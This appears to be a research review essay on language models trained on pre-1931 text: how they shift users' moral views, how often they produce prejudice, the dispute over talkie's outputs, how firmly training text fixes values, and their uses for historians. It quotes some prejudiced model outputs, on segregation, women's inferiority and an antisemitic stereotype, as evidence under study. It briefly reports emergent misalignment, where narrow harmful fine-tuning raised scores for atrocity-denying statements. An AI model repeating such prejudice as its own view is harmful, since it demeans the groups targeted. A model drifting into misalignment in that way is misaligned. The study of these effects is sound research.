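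The decline score is a participant's rating of people today minus their rating of people 100 years ago. A negative score means the participant perceives a decline. For example, someone who gives 5 for today and 6 for the past scores −1.

| | talkie, before | talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
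| Average decline score | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
| Share who think people valued morality more 100 years ago | 61.2% | 40.5% | 53.8% | 50.4% |

On average, the decline score rose by 0.87 points among people who used talkie and by 0.08 among those who used GPT-5.5, a difference of 0.79 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Dividing this difference by the typical spread of the changes between people gives an effect size of *d* = 0.56, which psychologists usually call medium. Ratings of people today hardly changed, so the score rose mainly because participants thought worse of people in the past. A second set of ratings, on how well people lived up to their own values, showed a smaller effect in the same direction (0.61 points).

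Random assignment makes it very likely that the talkie condition caused the change, but it is harder to say which part of that condition was responsible. Participants knew they were talking to a model trained on old text, and some may have guessed what the study was about. talkie also differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and fluency. The paper suggests using talkie's modern twin for a closer comparison, although the released twin is a base model and would first need the same post-training to hold a conversation.

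Another comparison, with GPT-5.5 told to answer as someone from 1930, would be easier to run and perhaps more informative. If that moved the ratings just as much, people would be reacting to old-fashioned opinions, whether those came from a vintage model or a modern one playing a role. A decline score that compares today with 20 years ago also rose by 0.30 points more with talkie than with GPT-5.5, even though talkie has no information about either time. The authors think participants may have adjusted their ratings of people 20 years ago to fit their new view of 1930. That is plausible, but a general drop in regard for the past would produce the same result.

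The participants' new ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, either. Nobody measured how much people valued kindness in the 1920s, and the surveys behind the illusion of moral decline don't go back that far. In the free conversations, participants steered towards women's rights, race, homosexuality and abortion, where they expected the greatest differences, and then rated the period on kindness and honesty. They also saw a simplified picture of talkie's answers, because the team picked one answer per sentence from talkie's majority side and preferred answers that a modern person could understand and guess. A participant who got the sentence on spanking never learned that talkie often gave the opposite answer.

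The effect on participants' own values was slight. They were more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to report seeing the past and present differently (*d* = 0.59), but hardly more likely to report reconsidering their own views (*d* = 0.12). The team last measured the effect within minutes of the conversation, so nobody knows whether it lasts until the next day.

### How often does prejudice appear?

Most reports of prejudice in vintage models come from people who were looking for it. Kocur, for example, prompted two of his Polish models with the heading "Kwestya żydowska w Galicyi" ("The Jewish question in Galicia"), a standard phrase of the period. The model with 107 million parameters produced a familiar hostile stereotype, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The one with 349 million parameters wrote something like a demographic report with made-up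 statistics. It put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at about 700,000, but a few lines later put the total number of Jews in the province at 82,000.

In Polish newspapers, a heading like that often introduced an attack. The output shows that the models can reproduce the genre, but not how often they would do so without such a prompt. When Kocur gave the larger model the opening of a news item, "We are informed from Warsaw that", it produced a birth announcement and news of an exhibition and a rally of Austrian millers.

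Kocur then tested the larger model more systematically. He generated 2,577 continuations of prompts taken from documents that mention no national, ethnic or religious group, and used a word list to find the 320 (12.4%) that named one. He read 32 of these in random order, with the loaded terms unmarked. Using a written definition of prejudice, he judged three to be prejudiced.

Those three cases are 9.4% of the passages he read. If the same share holds for the other 288, about 1.2% of all continuations from neutral prompts contain prejudice against a named group. Because this estimate rests on only three cases, the plausible range is wide, from about 0.4% to 3%. The true figure could also be higher because the word list misses some references.

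Reading all 320 passages would narrow the range, and a language model could do it in minutes. Kocur tried this with five modern models on 301 passages picked out by an earlier version of the word list. The strictest model judged 120 of them prejudiced (39.9%), and the most lenient judged 19 (6.3%). Clarifying the definition between two runs changed no model's rate by more than 1.7 percentage points, so the disagreement must come from something else. Kocur was right to rely on his own small count. These results suggest that when a single AI judge scores the values of vintage models, the choice of judge could affect the scores more than the choice of model.

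Counting the prejudiced passages in the newspapers themselves, by the same definition, would show whether the model reproduces its sources faithfully in this respect. A rate of about one in 86 would suggest that it does, while a rate of one in 500 would mean that the model produces prejudiced passages more often than its sources do. Kocur has published the corpus, so someone could count them now.

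### Ranke-4B and the view from 1913

Ranke-4B's developers make stronger claims for their models' opinions. On their project page, quoted in the forum thread *On what data is it trained?*, they ask readers to imagine interviewing "thousands of educated individuals from 1913" about peace, progress, gender roles or empire. In their example, the 1913 model is asked about the gravest dangers to peace and answers with tensions in the Balkans or the ambitions of Austria and Germany. The developers attribute this answer to what the newspapers of the time contained.

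A commenter in the thread objects that text up to 1913 could include Homer, the Scholastics and everything since, so it is odd to call the result the viewpoint of 1913. The objection is right in general, but it applies least to this example, because a question about present dangers to peace naturally draws on recent news, and the Balkan Wars took place in 1912 and 1913. A question about the duties of a wife doesn't draw on recent news in the same way, so a convincing reply about the Balkans is poor evidence that the model's replies about women or empire reflect the views of 1913.

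It is also unclear whose view of 1913 the example reflects. A reader of the London or Paris press might well have named Austro-German ambitions as the danger, while many readers in Berlin would have named Russia's growing army or an alliance that seemed to surround them. Samples chosen by the makers can't settle whether the model reproduces that disagreement or gives everyone the same answer, even if all the samples are genuine. Göttlich and colleagues could show which it does by sampling its answers in several languages.

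### The dispute over talkie's prejudice

Anyone can use talkie on a public web page. In July 2026, three doctoral students sharply criticized it in Active History. Jacob Polay and Jessica Jack study history, and Chloë Farr works on computer transcription of archives. They asked talkie whether it would let a black professor teach its child. It answered that it would not, and that "Black and white should be kept separate." They also quote a reply that calls women intellectually inferior to men.

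They object mainly that talkie presents such opinions as a confident answer from "1930", without indicating who held or disputed them. They think the training text is probably dominated by white, male and elite writers, so that talkie "speaks confidently for the past in the voice of its narrowest slice". Farr recalls raising gaps in the corpus with two of talkie's makers five months before the release, and getting only vague interest.

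Levine and colleagues released talkie with a warning that it reflects the culture and values of its training texts and can offend. They later added a second model that checks messages and hides the ones it flags behind a "Show it anyway" button. Polay, Farr and Jack want a warning that explains that the answer is incomplete as history and at best a narrow view of the past. They also criticise the team for not using post-training to restrain the model, as companies routinely do with models trained on bigoted web text. They say the team regarded this as improperly influencing its answers.

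Kocur makes the fullest case for leaving the prejudice in, though he isn't answering these critics. Polish print before 1918 contained much antisemitic, nationalist, colonial and misogynist writing. He argues that a model that reproduces this prejudice has learned its sources without sanitising them, and that suppressing the prejudice would make the model less useful for historical research.

The builders are right about post-training. If it had taught talkie to refuse questions about race or to condemn segregation, the model's answers would reflect its trainers' preferences. Users could easily conclude that writers in 1930 were more enlightened than they were, which would be a worse distortion than the one critics complain about.

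But the builders' argument needs more support than they have given it. Prejudiced output counts as evidence about the past only if someone compares it with the training text on the same subject, because a model can exaggerate its sources or invent things in their style, as the population figures for Galicia show. The makers of talkie also influenced its output by choosing the texts and having Claude rate the replies. Outsiders can make the comparison for Kocur's models and for TypewriterLM, but not for talkie. The demand by Polay, Farr and Jack for the training data is therefore the strongest part of their case, and anyone who defends talkie's prejudice as evidence ought to support it.

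The critics are less convincing when they describe the belief in women's inferiority as largely that of a white elite. In Gallup polls from the later 1930s, roughly four in five Americans opposed a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. This suggests that low expectations of women were widespread, although the polls did not measure belief in women's inferiority. A label that attributed such views to the elite would also mislead users.

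Showing users the disagreement of the time would be more useful. W. E. B. Du Bois and Ida B. Wells published attacks on racial segregation long before 1931, and talkie's training text may well include some of them, but a single reply leaves them out. The chat page could generate 25 replies to a question, display one from each side and show how often each side came up. Placing a short passage from a real writer next to each reply would make it harder to mistake the reply for a historical source.

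The two camps are closer than they seem, because a filter or label on a public page doesn't change the model's weights, and researchers can still study the unfiltered output. Kocur himself advises against letting the public chat with his models without a filter and a visible explanation. The experiment by Yakura and colleagues supports his advice to include an explanation. Participants knew that talkie was a model trained on old text, but a single session with it still noticeably lowered their opinion of people who lived a century ago.

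## How firmly does the training text fix the values a model expresses?

Old text could fix a model's values in three senses. It could set the range of views the model can produce, set the default view, which the model produces most often when the prompt doesn't favour a side, or limit how far later training can move that default. A model trained on text up to 1930 might be able to produce a wide range of views, express a hostile one by default, and still switch to the opposite view after training on a few hundred new examples. So evidence for one of these claims is of little use in judging the others.

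### A mixture of writers

Old books disagree with each other, and a base model learns to continue all of them. In 1882 a commission of the British government in India credited Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British official, with the victory of English-language education there. In 1922 the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu replied that Indians had led the way, and that the Hindu College was older than Macaulay's minute on the subject. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of passages in a test of how well models represent English writing from 1831 to 1930. Both could easily be in the same training corpus.

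One way to describe what a model does with such a corpus is to treat it as a mixture of kinds of writer:

*P*(answer | prompt) = Σ *P*(writer | prompt) × *P*(answer | writer, prompt)

For each kind of writer the prompt might suggest, the formula multiplies the chance that such a person is writing by the chance that they would give the answer, then adds up the results.

Suppose a 1930 corpus contains three kinds of writer on women's suffrage. Suffragists favour it in 97% of their answers, opponents in 5%, and reference and news writers in 50%. These numbers are invented.

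| Prompt | Suffragists | Opponents | Reference and news | Chance of a favourable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question | 35% | 45% | 20% | 46% |
| The opening of a suffrage pamphlet | 90% | 3% | 7% | 91% |
| The opening of a hostile sermon | 5% | 85% | 10% | 14% |

For the plain question, the sum is 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50, or about 0.46. The model's parameters and range are the same in all three rows, but only the first row gives its default. That default depends partly on how much each side published and partly on who tended to begin a page with a plain question. If most such pages in the corpus came from catechisms and debating manuals, their writers would get most of the weight.

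How common a view is in the training text limits what a model says by default much more tightly than what it can be prompted to say. By Bayes' rule, a prompt multiplies the odds that one kind of writer is writing rather than another by how much more probable the prompt is from the first than from the second. Suppose opponents of some reform outnumber supporters in the corpus by 1,000 to 1. A pamphlet opening that is 10,000 times as probable from a supporter would still make the odds 10 to 1 that a supporter is writing. So a model can express a view after a one-paragraph prompt even if that view almost never appears in its ordinary answers.

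If nobody had put a view into print, a prompt can't suggest a writer who expressed it. A model may still be able to assemble the view from parts, much as talkie wrote a simple program after seeing a few examples. Writers before 1931 often argued that the law should treat all citizens alike, and a model could apply that argument to a group those writers ignored. It is unclear how readily vintage models do this with moral arguments.

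The mixture account resembles a more general theory from research on modern models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) attributes this theory, the "persona selection model", to Marks and colleagues. The theory is that a language model constantly picks the persona that best fits the context, because pretraining taught it to continue each text as its writer would.

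Some evidence supports the claim about context. Every question in Chronologic describes the supposed writer, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. When Underwood and colleagues shuffled these descriptions so that GPT-5.4 received the wrong ones, its score on passages it had to write fell from 68.0 to 54.3 out of 100. Its scores on fill-in-the-blank and knowledge questions fell by only six or seven points. This fits the idea that the description mostly affects answers that depend on who is writing.

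The experiment doesn't show that GPT-5.4 contains separate writers, though Dvorkina (2025) built a system with something like them. In *Temporal Adaptation Techniques in Diachronic Language Modelling*, she fine-tuned copies of OLMo, an open modern model, on different historical periods and trained another component to weight their predictions for each text. She could estimate when a text was written from those weights. An ordinary model such as talkie has no separate copies to inspect, so the formula describes how it behaves, not how it works internally, and the division into three kinds of writer is a simplification.

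The same arithmetic suggests why a little post-training might have a large effect. If a supporter is three times as likely as an opponent to write each training example, ten examples multiply the odds that the writer is a supporter by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The true effect would be smaller, because real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly and ten examples on one theme are not ten independent pieces of evidence. But making a model favor one writer it can already imitate over another should take far less training than teaching it to imitate a new one.

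### Moving a modern model into the past

Most of the evidence on how easily prompting or later training can change a model comes from attempts to make modern models imitate the past. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens first tried prompting alone. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a paragraph from a book published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then evaluated the results with a smaller model they had trained to estimate publication dates.

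Most of GPT-4o's continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose. The team measured the mismatch with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of estimated dates have the same distribution. GPT-4o's divergence from the real books was 0.310 with one example in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples didn't help. The team also tested GPT-1914, a small vintage model they had trained from scratch on books from 1880 to 1914 at a notional cost of $1,440. Its divergence was 0.006, although its paragraphs made less sense.

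Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on about 2,000 passages from the period, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, had a divergence of only 0.002. But text can score well with a program that estimates dates just by using old-fashioned phrasing, so the team set a harder test for human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. Some differences were factual, as in an encyclopedia entry on Alsace from when it belonged to Germany. Others were in attitude, as in descriptions of places outside Europe that include racial generalisations.

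The team turned the passages into questions and answers and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of them at a time, for $29.50 in total. They tested it only on questions it hadn't trained on. Three experts judged whether answers were plausible for 1914. Other experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a real period source.

| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real one |
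|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Real text from 1905–1914 | – | 56% |

Readers picked the real text 83 times and the fine-tuned model's answers 45 times. They would have picked the two equally often if they had been equally convincing. The model's answers were less convincing, but fine-tuning still changed them considerably for only $29.50.

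It is hard to say how much of the movement was in values, because readers judged facts, style and attitude together. They also found the judgements difficult. The experts who rated plausibility agreed with each other 79% of the time, and one problem they faced was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Without an answer to that question, a reader can't tell whether a model has reached the attitudes of 1914 or gone past them.

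The result on prompting is also out of date on style. In the Chronologic tests, GPT-4o's answers sounded on average 79 years too recent, while those of GPT-6 Astra, using prompts alone, were only about four years off. On a separate measure of how closely prose resembles authentic human writing from the period, GPT-6 Astra still scored only 23.7 out of 100. Underwood and colleagues find that such models tend to caricature the past, for example by making women in nineteenth-century dialogue excessively pious. So a modern model asked for old values may now exaggerate them, and a reader who expects the past to be shocking could easily mistake the exaggeration for authenticity.

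Fine-tuning reduced the style problem in the same tests, raising GPT-4.1's score for resembling authentic prose from 11.9 to 88.4. Its score for composing suitable passages also rose, from 44.0 to 53.8, but its score on fill-in-the-blank questions fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

#### Facts and their consequences

A prompt can make a model ignore a later fact more easily than the consequences of that fact. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this by telling three modern models that their knowledge ended at an earlier date. In one example, the cutoff was 2018 and the question was which year Tokyo would hold the Olympics. The right answer is 2020, the year scheduled at the time. A model that answers 2021 is using its knowledge of the pandemic, which delayed the Games but isn't mentioned in the question.

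When asked directly about something that had changed after the supposed cutoff, the models switched to the older answer 82.5% of the time. For words that had gained a new meaning, the success rate was 70.0%, though this counted any movement towards the old meaning. For questions like the one about Tokyo, the rate was 19.2%.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better on those indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains from prompts built around recall, again largest on questions where the later knowledge matters only indirectly. Prompted cutoffs are therefore working better than they did, and the 19.2% shouldn't be taken as a permanent limit.

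Moral attitudes probably resemble the Tokyo case more than the direct one. A modern model told that it is 1913 will presumably leave out the Civil Rights Act. But a question about segregated schools doesn't mention the Act, and the model's answer can still reflect what people concluded from the decades of argument around it. This is an argument by analogy, since neither study tested attitudes. Reasoning may also help less with attitudes, because the feeling that a remark is cruel has no date a model can check, whereas it can work out that the pandemic came after 2018.

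### Does role-play reach what the model treats as true?

A modern model can answer as someone in 1882 would have without losing what it learned from later text. Sturgeon and colleagues studied this with ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five general types of person from particular periods. For each of these 15 characters, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible "luminiferous aether" carries light, and 120 false statements that the character would have rejected.

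To examine the model's internal state as well as its answers, the team used a probe, a simple statistical classifier applied to the numbers inside a model as it processes a sentence. They trained it on 1,600 plain factual statements, half of them true, and set the scale so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. If role-play changed what the model internally treats as true, the score of the statement about the aether should rise.

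For each character, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open modern model, on 300 questions and answers in that character's voice. After this training, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When the researchers wrote one of those beliefs into the model's reply and then objected that many experts disagreed, the model stood by it 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would have accepted. It often stayed in character while backing down.

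Open Character Training, a more thorough method, had more effect. Developers write a short description of a character's voice and outlook, train the model to prefer answers that fit the description, and then train it on the character's reflections about itself. Llama trained this way defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them consistently in 70% of follow-up questions. The probe's score rose by 0.12. The rate at which the model denied modern facts that the character would have rejected also rose, by 37.5 percentage points.

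Training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general, an effect known as "emergent misalignment". This training caused the largest internal change even though it had nothing to do with history. It raised the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. A comparable amount of training on a character had less effect, so the kind of examples matters as well as the number.

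These results concern facts, so applying them to values requires care. "Light travels through the aether" is false, and a probe trained on true and false statements may detect that, although it may instead detect how plausible a sentence sounds. "A wife should obey her husband" is not true or false in the same way, so the probe's score for it would be hard to interpret. Testing whether a model maintains a claim when challenged works better for values, because it measures how durable an expressed value is without needing a theory of what the model believes.

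The test could reveal a similar gap in the opposite direction in vintage models. A model with old pretraining and a little modern post-training might say that wives should be free to work, then abandon that position after one objection. Researchers who scored only its first answers would classify this model as modern.

### Small training sets with wide effects

If the mixture account is roughly right, training a model on one subject should change its views on others, because the same people wrote about both. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found this effect in modern models. They fine-tuned the models on 200 dry economics questions with answers that leaned left or right, and the models then expressed left-wing or right-wing views on subjects far from economics. Examples about music, such as a preference for country music, had a similar effect.

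Conservative writers are more likely to give a right-leaning answer about tariffs, so training on many such answers raises their weight in the formula on every topic. The model could already predict what those writers tend to think about crime or the family, and the training only had to make them the default.

Hints about a person can lead a model to answer as that person without any change to its parameters. Berczi and colleagues describe this as a form of "weird generalization", in which a model draws a much broader conclusion from examples than their content calls for. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same method with their historical figures, putting up to 32 questions and answers about a figure's life into the prompt without naming the person. The more facts the prompt contained, the more often the model answered as that figure. It also marked down the figure's false beliefs less than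 other false statements on the same topics. Neither neutral facts nor a mix of facts from different lives produced this pattern.

Views from the past remain latent in modern models, and a few hundred examples, or a few dozen well-chosen facts, can bring them out. Pretraining on the web therefore doesn't firmly fix the values a model expresses. But the views that emerge may come more from modern accounts of the past than from old books. A modern model's training text includes what historians, novelists and film critics have written about the Victorians, and the Victorians they describe are more consistent, and often more prudish, than the ones who wrote letters to newspapers.

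Moving a vintage model towards modern values should be harder in one respect than moving a modern model towards past ones. A modern model's training text includes much old writing and many descriptions of the past, but a clean vintage model's text includes nothing written after its cutoff date. Modern post-training could therefore easily move talkie towards a view that some people already held before 1931, such as opposition to the death penalty, but a view that almost nobody had published by then would take more training.

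Little direct evidence exists on how firmly the training text fixes a model's values. Luo and colleagues gave one base model two different rounds of post-training, but both used answers from old documents, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of modern answers. The course project that rebuilt Mr. Chatterbox provides evidence about style but not opinions.

### Separating the text from the post-training

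GPT-5.5 and talkie took opposite sides on ten of twelve moral subjects. This contrast does not isolate the effect of old text, because GPT-5.5 is also far more capable and the two models had very different post-training. *Time Machine Experiments* acknowledges the general problem that no available model differs from a vintage one in its cutoff alone. It therefore attributes its results to the vintage model as a whole, not to the date of its text.

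An experiment that varies both pretraining and post-training would separate their effects. Researchers would take two base models of the same size, one pretrained on old text and one on web text. They would give one copy of each a period post-training and another copy a modern one, then ask all four models the same moral questions. The table shows invented numbers for three possible outcomes. Each number is the percentage of answers that take the side most common in print before 1931.

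| Possible outcome | Old text, period post-training | Old text, modern post-training | Web text, period post-training | Web text, modern post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text matters more | 80% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Post-training matters more | 80% | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Old answers need both | 80% | 15% | 15% | 10% |

Comparing a vintage chat model with an ordinary modern one shows only the first and last figures in each row. Those figures always differ by 70 points, but for a different reason in each row.

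With all four figures, we can calculate the effect of the text as the average gap between old and web pretraining when the post-training is the same. In the top row, that is ((80 − 20) + (70 − 10)) ÷ 2, or 60 points. The effect of post-training, calculated the same way, is ((80 − 70) + (20 − 10)) ÷ 2, or 10 points. In the middle row, the effect of the text is 10 points and the effect of post-training is 60.

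In the bottom row, both averages are 35 points, but the effect of old text depends heavily on the post-training. Old text makes a difference of 65 points when the post-training is from the period and only 5 when it is modern. A result like this would mean that old pretraining has a large effect, but ordinary modern post-training removes nearly all of it. This would be the most worrying of the three outcomes for anyone who hopes to use a vintage chat model as evidence about the past, because every modern influence in post-training would be a serious problem.

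#### What talkie already allows

Levine and colleagues have already done half of the expensive work by releasing both talkie's base model and its web-trained twin, which talkie's Hugging Face page describes as "provided for controlled comparisons". But the twin has no chat version, and talkie's own chat version mixes the two kinds of post-training, because it learned from old manuals and then from a modern judge. Researchers would therefore have to produce all four chat models themselves from the two base models.

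Most of the data for this already exists. The period version could use the larger of the two training sets that Luo and colleagues built from old documents, or a sample of it. The modern version could use the same questions with new answers written by a current model, so the two sets would differ only in the answers. Fixed examples would also be better than talkie's online method, under which each of the four models would learn from its own replies and so from different material.

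Even this design couldn't isolate the effect of the text's date, since the twin's web pages also differ from talkie's sources in genre and subject. But it would rule out differences in size, architecture and post-training, which are now the most obvious rival explanations.

The number of questions matters more than the number of answers to each. Suppose the gap between two models varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With twelve questions, the average gap would be uncertain by about 13 points either way, too much to detect a modest effect. With fifty, it would be uncertain by about 6. Repeating the post-training several times would show how much the answers vary by chance from one run to the next. Repeating the pretraining would be too expensive for most groups, so it would remain unclear how much the two base models differ by chance.

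A smaller study could skip post-training and measure the two base models' defaults by comparing the probabilities they assign to approving and disapproving sentence endings. Underwood and colleagues have compared how well the two models predict period text, but have not compared them on moral questions. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full crossed experiment.

Researchers could usefully test the mixture account by sorting the questions in advance according to how much support each modern view had in print before 1931. The account predicts that modern post-training will shift talkie most on subjects where the old text was divided, such as the death penalty, and least where it was nearly unanimous, such as same-sex relations. If post-training shifted answers on both kinds of subject equally, the share of writers who held a view would matter less than the account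 implies, and the model would probably be learning the modern answers from the post-training itself.

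## What can historians and social scientists learn from these models?

Psychologists can't survey people from past societies, so they infer past attitudes from records of marriages, divorces and crimes or from the language of old books. *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024) proposes training models on the writings of past societies and using simulated members of those societies as research participants. Other scholars want to use such models to explore how writers of a period connected ideas. The two uses require very different amounts of supporting evidence.

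### Simulated participants

Varnum and colleagues, quoted in Popular Science, suggest that researchers might compare how readily simulated Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games, or explore medieval European attitudes to gender roles. The paper calls these simulated people "faux individuals".

In one common economic game, a player offers a stranger a share of some money. The stranger can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. A real player's choice is informative because the player has money at stake. A model has none, so its choice shows at most how people wrote about fairness in its training text.

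Some of the societies also left too little text to train a model. The Vikings left mostly short runic inscriptions, and Icelanders wrote down the sagas about them centuries later. The surviving literature of classical Latin has fewer than ten million words by the usual counts, enough for a model of less than a million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Varnum expects the work to start with the last 100 or 150 years.

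In Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Varnum cites an encouraging study that repeated 70 large survey experiments on modern people, using simulated participants. The results correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. But a correlation doesn't show that the simulated effects were the right size, because it could be perfect even if every effect were three times too large.

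*The AI interviewer* describes a less favorable result from Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect differs between groups or conditions. Historians often care most about interactions, such as whether a wife's earnings troubled clerks more than farmers. Newer models may do better, but the larger difficulty is that researchers can't check simulations of the Romans against living people, as they could with these experiments.

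Varnum accepts that the surviving texts overrepresent the educated elite. As one remedy, he suggests weighting the simulated answers using what psychologists know about social class today. But this assumes that class affected attitudes in the past as it does now, which is one of the things researchers might want to find out from such a study.

Weighting also can't recover views that are missing from the text. If labourers made up 70% of the population but wrote only 20 of 1,000 passages on a subject, weighting by population would make those 20 passages count for 70% of the result, and the labourers who got into print were probably unusual.

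Göttlich and colleagues, who built Ranke-4B, somewhat more cautiously call their models "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their era, which doesn't imply that the models stand for individual people. Even so, "witness" suggests too much. A court can ask a witness where she was standing and how she knows what happened, but an answer that draws on millions of pages doesn't come from any one observer.

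### Breen's ranking of uses

The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie as a volunteer before its release, ranks the possible uses of vintage models from worst to best in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* He first rejects using them as a replacement for reading historical sources. He also rejects using a chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln to learn Lincoln's private thoughts, because a model has no access to the inner life of anyone whose words it was trained on.

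Breen's tests show how little talkie resembles a person of 1930. He asked 100 instances what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. One reply named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his expected successor. He also asked 70 instances about their age, home and profession. Most of the answers described men, and a surprising number gave London as home. The professions included physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor (someone who set type for printers). The model's default persona roughly matches the people who wrote or printed its training text.

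He then describes four uses that he thinks could work:

| Use, in Breen's order | His example | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the "mental furniture" of a writer or era | Fine-tune a vintage model on the works of Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit scholar, and see which authorities it cites on volcanoes | Read what Kircher and his contemporaries wrote about volcanoes |
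| Counterfactuals | Ask a model with a 1911 cutoff how likely a world war is | Score many such forecasts against what happened |
| Comparing genres | Post-train talkie on Old Bailey trial records instead of etiquette manuals | Compare its answers with testimony left out of the training |
| Simulating groups | Build a thousand ordinary French people from wills, parish records and letters, and have them debate the monarchy | Unclear |

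The last use Breen describes, which he finds the most interesting, is the hardest to test. He says the simulated French debate would generate "structured speculation" rather than reveal what happened in 1789. But historians can learn very little from a simulation that could never turn out wrong.

He also suggests re-running parliamentary debates with personas built from members' own papers and speeches, which is a better place to start because parliaments record how each member voted. Researchers could choose votes from just after a model's cutoff, use the simulation to predict each member's vote, and see whether it does better than assuming that everyone follows their party.

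### Following one custom from question to documents

Underwood and colleagues propose a more modest study of manners. A researcher would select advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how the probability a model assigns to it changes with the date, country or genre given in the prompt. Suppose a historian wants to know what it implied around 1900 when an unmarried woman went out with a man without a chaperon. Many writers took the rule for granted without stating it, so a search for the word "chaperon" would miss much of the evidence.

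The historian could use TypewriterLM's base model, because its training corpus is public. The prompt would begin like a page from an American etiquette book or novel of a given year and end with "Miss Hale went to the theatre with Mr. Reed, and her mother was". The historian would record the odds of "displeased" against "pleased" as the next word, then repeat the test with "Mr. Reed and her aunt" in place of "Mr. Reed". Dividing the first odds by the second largely cancels the model's general preference for either word, so the result mostly reflects the aunt's absence. The numbers below are invented.

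| Opening of the prompt | Odds of "displeased", no aunt | Odds of "displeased", with aunt | First ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etiquette book, 1880 | 6 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Etiquette book, 1905 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Novel, 1880 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Novel, 1905 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The effect of the aunt's absence falls by a third in etiquette books and by two thirds in novels. This suggests novelists relaxed about unchaperoned evenings sooner than etiquette writers did, but this is still only a hypothesis.

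The historian should next test whether the pattern holds across at least twenty pairs with different names, outings and relatives, since one odd sentence could produce all of it. The model may also ignore the year in the prompt. When Underwood and colleagues asked talkie's chat version to write for particular dates, its prose sounded on average about 13 years too late. The historian can check for this by changing 1880 to 1905 and seeing whether "motor-car" becomes more likely relative to "carriage". If it doesn't, the historian has no reason to expect the model to track a change in manners.

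Training a separate model for each period would avoid this problem. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five small models, one for each of five consecutive periods, and used them to find changes in words and their meanings. These models kept the periods apart better than fine-tuned versions of an existing model did, though there is a trade-off with fluency.

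The historian then turns to the corpus, which should contain many descriptions of evening outings in dated novels and etiquette books. The historian could draw 100 passages at random from each of the four groups and have someone read them without seeing the dates. If 60% of the novel passages from around 1880 contain disapproval and 30% of those from around 1905 do, the fall is 30 percentage points, give or take 13, which would confirm the change in novels.

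It still wouldn't show what families allowed. The historian needs to learn that from letters, diaries and reports of breach-of-promise trials, in which witnesses described real courtships. If these documents contradict the model, the historian should believe the documents.

The evidence for a finding must ultimately come from documents, and the model only helps a historian decide where to look. This can still be valuable, because a historian could ask the model about fifty customs in an afternoon before choosing one to research for a year.

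### Chronologic: testing how well models fit the period

A study like this needs a model whose probabilities match period writing. Underwood and colleagues built Chronologic partly to test whether models meet this requirement. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. The team started with a random selection from Harvard's digitised books and dropped well-known authors, whose work commercial models might have memorised. They then added neglected perspectives, including works by women, the life story of a man who had been enslaved, and books in English from publishers in Ireland, India, China and Japan.

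To check for memorisation, the team asked four modern models to fill in obscure names in passages from 16 of the books. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

Every question comes with a frame that gives its context. For factual questions, the frame may be only a date and a country, but for opinion questions it usually describes a particular writer and kind of book.

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
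|---|---|---|
| Cloze (filling in missing text) | 359 | Supply a missing clause in an American writer's 1910 book on Argentina |
| Generation (writing a passage or line of dialogue) | 273 | Explain the fate of the soul as a New York theosophical periodical would have done in 1903 |
| Knowledge, inference and abstention | 234 | Give the main advantage of a ferrite rod antenna, as a hobbyist's radio book of 1924 would |

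Ferrite rod antennas didn't exist until the 1940s, so the right answer to the last example is "insufficient information", and a model that lists their real advantages fails.

#### Choosing between answers

Underwood and colleagues score the models in two ways. For likelihood scoring, they give a model the real answer along with several wrong or anachronistic ones, and measure the average probability per token of each. The table shows how often the real answer had the highest average.

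| Model | Cloze | Constrained generation | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie-1930, chat | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
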